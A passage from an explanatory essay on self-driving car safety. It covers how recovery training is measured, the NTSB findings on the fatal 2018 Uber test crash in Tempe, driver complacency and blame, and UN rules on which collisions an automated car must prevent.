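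*AutoAgent0* does not retrain the underlying policy, so the policy cannot become bolder. Recoveries fell from 54 to 20 per kilometre once the car could use manoeuvres other than braking. The drop is probably weak evidence that the car was in less danger, since a car that only brakes can set off the alarm repeatedly behind the same obstacle.

The scoring rule allows some close driving. A path that fails the time-to-collision test for another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass if it makes good progress and keeps to its lane. In a trial on 34 routes, the team raised the pass mark from 0.43 to 0.60, which rules out such paths. Collisions fell from two to one, but drives that ran out of time rose from two to eight. At 0.84, there were no collisions and 12 drives timed out. The numbers are small, but they suggest that how close the car drives to danger depends a good deal on the pass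 mark.

### What a fair test would measure

The three methods define a successful recovery differently, so their success rates are not comparable. In *CRRL*, the car only has to exceed 5 km/h, so a car heading into a wall could count as recovered. AutoAgent0's manoeuvre has to end in five seconds of normal driving without trouble. Kieto's definition requires the car to return to its lane.

A recovery rate also reveals little about safety without the number of times the car got into trouble. If f(s) is how often the car enters danger of severity s over a given distance, and r(s) is the share of those situations from which it recovers, then

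number of crashes = sum over all s of f(s) · (1 − r(s)).

One way to measure severity is by how hard the car would have to brake to stop in time. The table uses invented numbers for a policy that becomes more skilful and bolder after recovery training.

| Braking needed | Before: times in danger per 10,000 km | Before: recovered | After: times in danger per 10,000 km | After: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
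| 3 to 5 m/s² | 20 | 95% | 40 | 99% |
| 5 to 7 m/s² | 4 | 50% | 10 | 75% |

The policy recovers more often at both levels of severity, and its overall recovery rate rises from 88% to 94%. But the crash rate falls only from 3 to 2.9 per 10,000 km, because the policy gets into danger twice as often. A test that started the car only in staged emergencies would show a large improvement.

A fair comparison would therefore take two versions of the same policy, trained on equal amounts of data, with recovery examples in only one of them. It would measure three things:

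- the collision rate in ordinary traffic, with simulated road users that can react;
- the recovery rate at each level of severity, leaving out unrecoverable states;
- how often each version gets into danger during ordinary driving, with danger that other road users cause counted separately.

The second measurement needs many more trials than these studies ran. Distinguishing a 90% recovery rate from a 95% one with reasonable confidence takes over 400 starts per policy at each level of severity, while *CRRL* used 20 runs per condition.

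The test should also record how long each version blocks a lane and how often it forces others to brake or swerve. Otherwise, a car that stops in an intersection and stays there would get a perfect score.

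## The fatal test drive in Tempe, 2018: who carried the risk

Simulated crashes hurt nobody, but developers also test their cars in ordinary traffic, where a safety driver is often the last protection against a mistake. That protection failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

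Uber kept 40 of these cars, all converted Volvo SUVs, in Tempe to test its software and collect data to improve it. Separate programs detected objects, predicted where they would go and planned the car's path, unlike ALVINN, which used a single learned policy. Uber called its safety drivers vehicle operators.

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

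### From detection to impact

The road was dry and lit by streetlights, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s (45 mph), the speed limit. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away.

| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
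| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each change erased the record of her movement. The software's design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

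At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second.

In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second. This gave it time to check that the danger was real and gave the operator time to take over, although no alarm sounded during that second. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

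The one-second period ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alarm sounded. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (17.4 m/s), and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the emergency began. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed nearly 27 m to stop. But police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in under 21 m if the brakes had acted at once, so the state was still recoverable, but only just.

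Even if the software had started braking without the one-second delay, its limit on how fast braking could build up meant the car would still have hit the pedestrian at about 15 m/s. With the higher limit that Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² per second, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 m/s.

Uber said the delay was a precaution against false alarms. This was a real concern, since a car that brakes for no reason may get hit from behind. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its software driving, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But needless braking is not always a serious danger. US regulators closed an investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas because they found little evidence of hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

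### The protections Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17 of them, Volvo's system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also re-created the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. An ordinary XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

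Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg or discouraged the driver from looking at a phone.

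A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. They usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation, so they may have missed many others.

### Why attention fails as the car improves

The operator had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her phone was streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that she had put it there. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 20 m/s to travel more than 500 m. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, the last time from six seconds until about one second before impact.

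The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 m from the point of collision. By the NTSB's calculation, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. This seems cautious, because a car braking at 9 m/s² needs 22 m to stop, which leaves 52 m, or about 2.6 seconds, to react. Both figures are longer than the 1.5 seconds an alert driver might need.

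An alarm doesn't guarantee a fast takeover either. Earlier in the same drive, the operator took control three seconds after the software warned her that it was about to disengage. That was a single, routine handover, but in an emergency, a car moving at 20 m/s would travel 60 m in those three seconds, and the alarm before the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The safety driver's conduct was extreme, but people often stop checking automated systems properly, a problem known as *automation complacency*. The NTSB cites examples from studies of simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and from accidents in aviation and shipping. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so they supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable.

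A simple calculation shows when this becomes dangerous. If f is the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes per 10,000 km, and m is the share that the supervisor fails to correct, then

crashes per 10,000 km = f × m.

Suppose that early software makes 100 such mistakes per 10,000 km and an alert supervisor misses 1% of them, causing one crash. Better software makes only ten, but the supervisor now looks away 34% of the time, as the Tempe operator did, and misses the same share of mistakes, causing 3.4 crashes. If the software improves to one mistake and the supervisor gets no worse, there are 0.34 crashes. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the middle stage of development can be the most dangerous, because the car still needs a supervisor but drives well enough to bore them.

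In HG-DAgger and similar methods, a supervisor who is looking at a phone misses a training example as well as a danger.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a break after two, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. A camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also restricted its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The NTSB found that these measures began to address the failures of oversight, but it had no later crash record to judge them by.

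### One conviction

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors.

The criminal cases divided the responsibility less evenly. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so another county's prosecutor decided whether to charge the company. In a letter about the case, Polk (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

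The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced a charge of negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NPR reports that the prosecutor said her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyers said a show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee. They also argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber sent operators out alone.

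### The case for learning on public roads

Supporters of early road use argue that it saves lives later. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the institute. In one scenario, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve with use and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect, and 580,000 lives are saved by 2070.

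In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the long run, and in nearly all it also saved more in the short run, according to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Kalra's husband ran a self-driving vehicle company at the time, but RAND says he had no influence on the research.

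The model supports selling cars that are already safer than human drivers, but it does not show that a developer should test a car whose safety nobody has established. The Tempe car's record also casts doubt on how much self-driving software improves through road use alone. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even used moving dummies to train its operators for these crossings, but the software still didn't account for them.

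After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber already knew enough before the crash to make these changes.

Supporters can reply that real roads also reveal dangers nobody has thought to simulate. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra expects cars to improve by meeting "all sorts of weird scenarios". This is a good reason to collect data on the road, but a person can often drive while the software only records.

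### Who agreed to take the risk?

Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB thought drugs may have impaired her judgement, but she had not agreed to take part in a test. RAND's totals don't settle this objection, because the people who die in tests are mostly not the people whom better cars save later.

People share the road with learner drivers without having agreed to it. Kalra compares automated cars to these drivers, noting that society lets new drivers on the road because that is where they improve. Elected governments make that choice for everyone, and Arizona's had allowed the tests. But new drivers have to meet some standard first, whereas Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications and have experts review each company's plans for dealing with inattentive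 operators. Kalra herself says nobody yet knows how to demonstrate that an automated car is safer than a human driver.

The operators agreed to the work, but Uber set the terms. It had them work alone and allowed up to ten hours of driving a day. It gave employees a way to ask for testing to stop only after the crash. Someone who needs the job may find it hard to refuse such conditions. But Uber had also banned phones and trained its operators for three weeks, and nothing about the job forced anyone to watch television. The operator's choice and Uber's design of the job both contributed to Herzberg's death, so the operator and Uber each bear some of the blame.

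In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame tends to fall on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose instruments misled them, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

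News outlets first blamed Uber for the Tempe crash in their headlines, but within days they shifted the blame to the distracted driver, according to MIT Technology Review. Tempe's police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault.

Elish notes that blame does not always fall this way. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

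Tempe only partly fits Elish's argument. The operator had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island, since she had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time. But the argument also covers jobs that people predictably do badly, such as supervising a car that rarely fails. The NTSB's report spread responsibility much more widely than the courts did, but it came out 20 months after the crash, long after the public had seen the video of the operator looking down.

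### Customers as supervisors

Paid safety drivers still supervise many test vehicles, including the robotaxis whose takeovers Zhou and colleagues used. But owners of cars with driver assistance now do the same job in far greater numbers. Uber's fleet in Tempe had 40 cars. On 9 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas with a system called Full Self-Driving, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

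NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua article reprinted by Sina as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Without the distance driven or the number of unreported cases, these figures don't show how often the system fails.

According to Xinhua, Tesla's website says that the driver must supervise the system while it drives. In 2015, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, likewise said of an earlier system that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. Elish quotes this as an example of a company promoting a car's autonomy while leaving all the responsibility with the driver. A customer normally has an ordinary driving licence, without the weeks of training Uber gave its operators or a colleague in the next seat.

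Customers can also supply training data, as the drivers of production cars did for Ren and colleagues. An article on AIhub extends Elish's idea to this kind of work, arguing that operators take the blame for failures and also make the constant small corrections that prevent most of them, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. When a developer trains on those corrections, the driver has acted as a human explorer, perhaps without knowing it. Nearby pedestrians, like Herzberg, have not agreed to the risk.

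Taking over does not always correct the error, though. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, and NHTSA opened an investigation. By then the agency had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

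A month later, federal investigators reported that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). This overrode Full Self-Driving (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). The evidence in this case points to the driver, so blaming the nearest human is not always a mistake. The case also shows a danger for training, because a program that treated every human takeover as correct would learn from this one to accelerate into a house.

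Some companies are removing the human supervisor from the car. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 and told the agency it planned to expand gradually. The cars have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have treated as not applying to such a car. Removing the supervisor eliminates the risk that one will look away from the road at the wrong moment, but it also leaves nobody inside who can brake for a pedestrian.

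## Who decides which dangers the agent sees: the UN rules on automated driving

A car with nobody on board who can brake has to get out of danger by itself. Before it goes on sale, somebody has to decide which dangers it must be able to escape and which crashes are excusable. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies both in detail for a more limited system, which drives on motorways while the person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. The regulation first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

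The system keeps a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation uses a simulated human driver to help determine what is preventable.

### The careful driver

An annex to the UN rules describes three dangerous situations. In a cut-in, another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the car. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, which may reveal a stopped vehicle. In the third situation, the vehicle ahead brakes hard. A crash counts as preventable if a "competent and careful" driver would avoid it in simulation.

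The annex offers two models of this driver. The first can only brake, and responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. The driver starts to assess the risk when the centre of the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. Smaller movements count as normal wandering.
2. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds. The driver sees a danger if the vehicles would collide in less than two seconds at their present speeds.
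3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver starts to brake.
4. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

This driver brakes 1.15 seconds after the other vehicle strays, a little sooner than the 1.5 seconds allowed for an alert driver in earlier examples. At up to 60 km/h and two seconds behind the vehicle ahead, the same driver can stop if that vehicle brakes at 1 g or cuts out to reveal a stationary vehicle.

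For cut-ins, the regulation also has a binding formula. The automated car must avoid a collision if

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. T is the time to collision in seconds at the moment when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs in order to lose the extra speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for delay. The formula applies only if the other vehicle is slower, keeps a steady speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. In other cut-ins, the driver models may serve as guidance.

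### Sorting one cut-in

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 20 m/s, and a car travelling at 12 m/s in the next lane starts moving into its lane at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The second car is 1.8 m wide and started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, so its tyre is 0.3 m past the marking once it has moved 1.15 m. By then, 0.775 seconds have passed since it was 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, and the first model driver needs another 0.375 seconds to start braking.

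At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the gap shrinks by 3.0 m in that time. It shrinks by another 4.3 m while the braking builds up and 2.2 m under full braking before the two speeds match, so the driver needs a gap of 9.5 m. The formula gives 8/12 + 0.35 = 1.02 seconds, which is 8.1 m at 8 m/s.

| Gap when the tyre is 0.3 m past the marking | First model driver | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9.5 m | Avoids the crash | Must avoid it |
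| 8.1 to 9.5 m | Crashes | Must avoid it |
| Less than 8.1 m | Crashes | May crash, but must still try to reduce the risk |

The formula is stricter than the model in the middle row. The annex allows for this, noting that an automated system may prevent some crashes that a human could not. With a gap of 6 m, a car that brakes exactly as the formula assumes would hit the other car at a relative speed of about 5 m/s.

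If the other car moved over at 2 m/s, its movement would be visible for less than 0.6 seconds, and the formula would no longer apply. The first model driver would then need a gap of 12.6 m, so the automated car could be excused for hitting a car that merged with a gap of 12 m.

The second model driver tries to anticipate trouble. It has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, or up to 6 m/s² if the danger is more urgent. In the original example, it starts to brake about 0.8 seconds before the first driver does. When the merge would leave a gap of 7 m if nobody braked, the second driver avoids the other car but the first hits it, and an automated car that also hit it would be excused under the formula.

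The line between preventable and unpreventable collisions depends partly on physics and partly on how much caution regulators expect from a good driver. Their choice affects everyone on the road, including people following the car who cannot see the vehicle about to merge.

### From fixed numbers to a safety case

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for systems that can do all the driving, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries regulate cars under two international agreements.

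One version is a global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the regulation into national law, but can decline if it gives a reason. The other version is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that use the UN's system of vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

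The new rules keep the careful driver as the standard but change the evidence manufacturers must provide. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required *safety case*, a documented set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer also needs a company-wide system for managing safety. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN forum that the rules rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

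A manufacturer's evidence has to cover normal driving, critical situations and failures of the system itself, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Deciding when that coverage is good enough is harder. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors name situations missing from the evidence and request more tests, including some at or beyond the limits of where the car is meant to drive. This power would be valuable because a manufacturer will not have tested for a danger it overlooked.

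The definition of a careful driver has also become less specific. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine what such a driver would do, and no single approach is presumed to be better. A manufacturer could presumably use either of the two driver models in Regulation No. 157 or build another. That flexibility makes sense for city streets, where three motorway situations would cover very little, but it also lets manufacturers influence which crashes count as preventable.

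In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in once the vehicles are on the road, through investigations and enforcement. In its comments on the draft global rules, Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, warned that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" under this system. The group wants independent experts or NHTSA to check them.

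The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects that nobody has defined how to measure "competent and careful", while American law requires safety standards in objective terms. Consumer Reports also wants measurable criteria, so the two mainly disagree about who should do the checking. China is preparing more detailed, mandatory national standards that build on the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

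### A test is not a training set

Regulation No. 157 specifies what a car must do but lets the developer decide what the car should learn from. The approval authority picks the speeds, gaps and road curves for the track tests. The authority must include difficult cases and, where they exist, some in which a collision is unavoidable. The regulation forbids tests that endanger the testers, who use soft dummies or driverless targets where needed.

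Tests still influence training. A developer who knows the cut-in formula can generate thousands of cut-ins with gaps just above the limit. That should make the car better at cut-ins, but it may not help much in other situations. When Li and colleagues trained a policy on an accident on a straight road, the policy still hit the obstacle every time on a curved road. An authority that varies its tests and keeps some secret is more likely to find such failures.

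Engineers influence the training data most directly, by choosing which recordings to keep and which to label carefully. Xu and colleagues summarise a common approach as a score for each scene:

V = w₁R + w₂U + w₃D.

R is how dangerous the scene is, U is how uncertain the model is about it, and D is how much the scene differs from the existing training data. The engineers set the three weights. The table uses invented scores to show how much the weights can matter.

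| Scene | R | U | D | V with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | V with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in on a motorway | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| A wheelchair user crosses between parked cars | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

If there is room for only one of the scenes, the first set of weights selects the cut-in and the second selects the wheelchair user. Defining R also requires a judgement, because time to collision alone doesn't reflect that a crash at the same speed usually does more harm to a pedestrian than to someone in a car.

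Programs that search for failures also choose scenes, but somebody has to define failure first. RoG-DAgger, for example, looks for crashes and broken traffic rules, so it would not pick out a car that passes a cyclist legally but frighteningly close. ReQueST's search for danger likewise depends on what its reward model already rates as bad.

Drivers shape the data whenever they take over, and many of the takeovers that Ren and colleagues used had little to do with danger. So people who buy cars with driver assistance have more influence than pedestrians over what the agent learns, and their takeovers mostly reflect what bothers drivers.

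### Who should choose?

Developers know best where their own policy fails. Xu and colleagues point out that those failures change with each version, so a scene that was useful last month may teach the new model nothing. A fixed official list would become outdated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to judge such systems in complex traffic. It wants regulators to set goals and let manufacturers choose the methods.

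But a company that knows about a danger may still not train for it, as Uber's neglect of pedestrians outside crosswalks showed. A company also has more reason to fix failures that annoy its customers than failures that only affect people outside the car.

Regulators can hold every company to the same minimum and require scenes that no customer would pay for. They also answer to elected governments, at least in democracies. Their main weakness is that they are slow. The global rules took about ten years to finish, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), while new driving models come out several times a year.

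The French transport directorate's *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024) describes two aims in European and UN work, which are to cover the widest possible range of foreseeable situations and to settle on a limited number of "essential" ones. A short official list of situations is easier to agree on and to test, but it is also easier to train for.

An independent body could collect near-accidents from all companies, so that each could learn from the others' mistakes without repeating them on the road. It could also keep a secret set of tests. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry similarly recommended that a neutral organisation keep a central catalogue of scenarios and use it to develop general standards. But such a body would depend on companies for its data and perhaps its money. Companies treat records of their failures as trade secrets,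 and the Alliance has already raised concerns about confidentiality in the new UN rules.

The people exposed to the risk have a different kind of claim, because they never agreed to share the road with a learning car and often know about local dangers, such as a school gate hidden behind a bus stop. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 52% wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how automated vehicles may use local roads, while 21% did not.

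Permission to use a road differs from control over training scenes, though, and residents cannot be expected to think of every rare failure. A majority might also forget the people most at risk, some of whom are too young to vote or are only visiting.

Several groups can share the choice of dangers. Developers are best placed to choose most of the training data because they can respond to each new failure. They should not also choose all the tests, and an independent body could set some of them in secret. Local people could add scenes to both the training data and the tests without having to design either. This arrangement would work only if a regulator could keep cars that fail the tests off the road.

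### Who appears in the lessons

The collision tests in Regulation No. 157 use cars, motorcycles and pedestrians as targets. In the tests where a motorcycle cuts in or brakes ahead, the requirement applies only if a standard dummy exists that is safe to use. In the crossing test, the pedestrian moves in plain view at 5 km/h. The car must avoid hitting the pedestrian when driving at up to 60 km/h, but above that speed it only has to try to reduce the chance of a collision. Authorities may add other targets, but the required tests do not include a running child or a wheelchair user.

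Such omissions are easier to defend on a motorway, where pedestrians are rare, than in a city. Training data can have the same gaps. In 2023, researchers at King's College London and Peking University found that eight pedestrian-detection programs missed children considerably more often than adults. Children are both smaller than adults and less common in recordings, so adding more examples might not eliminate the difference.

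A small delay in detection can cause a crash. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 7 m to stop. If it starts to brake 11 m from an adult, it stops in time. If it takes half a second longer to recognise a child in the same place, only 6 m remain when it starts to brake, and it hits the child at about 4 m/s.

The German commission's rules prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. A developer can write code that follows this rule and still produce a car that protects adults better than children, because the difference comes from what the car has learned to detect. To find this difference, the developer has to measure detection and recovery rates separately for each group, since an average over all pedestrians would hide it if children made up only a small share of them.

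The penalties used in training can also favour some road users by accident. ChauffeurNet, developed by Bansal and colleagues at Waymo, measures a collision by the number of overlapping pixels. A pedestrian covers far fewer pixels than a lorry, so the formula as written can penalise running someone over less than scraping a lorry. A developer could correct this by weighting each collision by the likely injury, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

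### When the escape is a swerve

Braking in a straight line mostly limits the danger to those already involved: the people in the car, in front of it and behind it. A swerve can save all of them but endanger a motorcyclist in the next lane. The training program counts either maneuver as correct if the recorded escape ended without a collision.

Regulation No. 157 permits a car to swerve across a lane marking in an emergency only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for both the people in the car and other road users. The car needs enough information about what is in front, beside and behind it, and must not hit anyone else on the new path. It should not plan to rely on a swerve for a danger that it could have detected earlier.

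The condition about information matters for taught manoeuvres. RoG-DAgger's expert program knows where the surrounding vehicles are, but the camera image from which the policy learns to swerve may not show a motorcyclist approaching from behind. If the lane it swerves into was empty in most examples, the policy may learn to swerve without checking. A developer could guard against this by removing examples in which the policy's sensors could not have confirmed that the lane was free, or by adding otherwise identical examples in which the lane is occupied and the right response is to brake.

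The German rules are stricter about bystanders. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but they prohibit weighing one victim against another and forbid those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people. Taken literally, the rules would rule out teaching a car to avoid a stopped lorry by driving onto an occupied pavement, even if more people were in the car than on the pavement. The commission also held that true dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer in advance.

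Most swerves are less clear because they add a small risk for someone else rather than a certain injury. Suppose braking alone would leave the car hitting a stopped vehicle at 7 m/s, which people wearing seat belts would probably survive. A swerve would avoid the vehicle but carry a 2% chance of hitting an unseen motorcyclist at high speed. The swerve may well cause fewer injuries on average, and a person in the car might prefer it, but the motorcyclist gains nothing from it. The German rule about people who are not involved is a reason to brake, though it does not settle how much risk to them is acceptable.

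The UN regulation leaves a similar question open for drivers in the next lane. In an ordinary lane change, the automated car may not force a driver behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². When it changes lanes to reach a safe stopping place, it should aim to keep that braking below 3.7 m/s². For an emergency swerve, the regulation requires only that the other driver not have to slow down "unmanageably".

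Suppose the car has slowed to 10 m/s and swerves in front of a motorcyclist who is 15 m behind and travelling at 20 m/s. A motorcyclist who brakes at once can avoid a collision by slowing at 3.3 m/s². If the rider takes one second to react, only 5 m remains, and avoiding a collision requires braking at 10 m/s², which few riders could manage. If an engineer labelled the swerve correct because the simulated motorcyclist reacted instantly, the car would learn to rely on a reaction that no real rider has.
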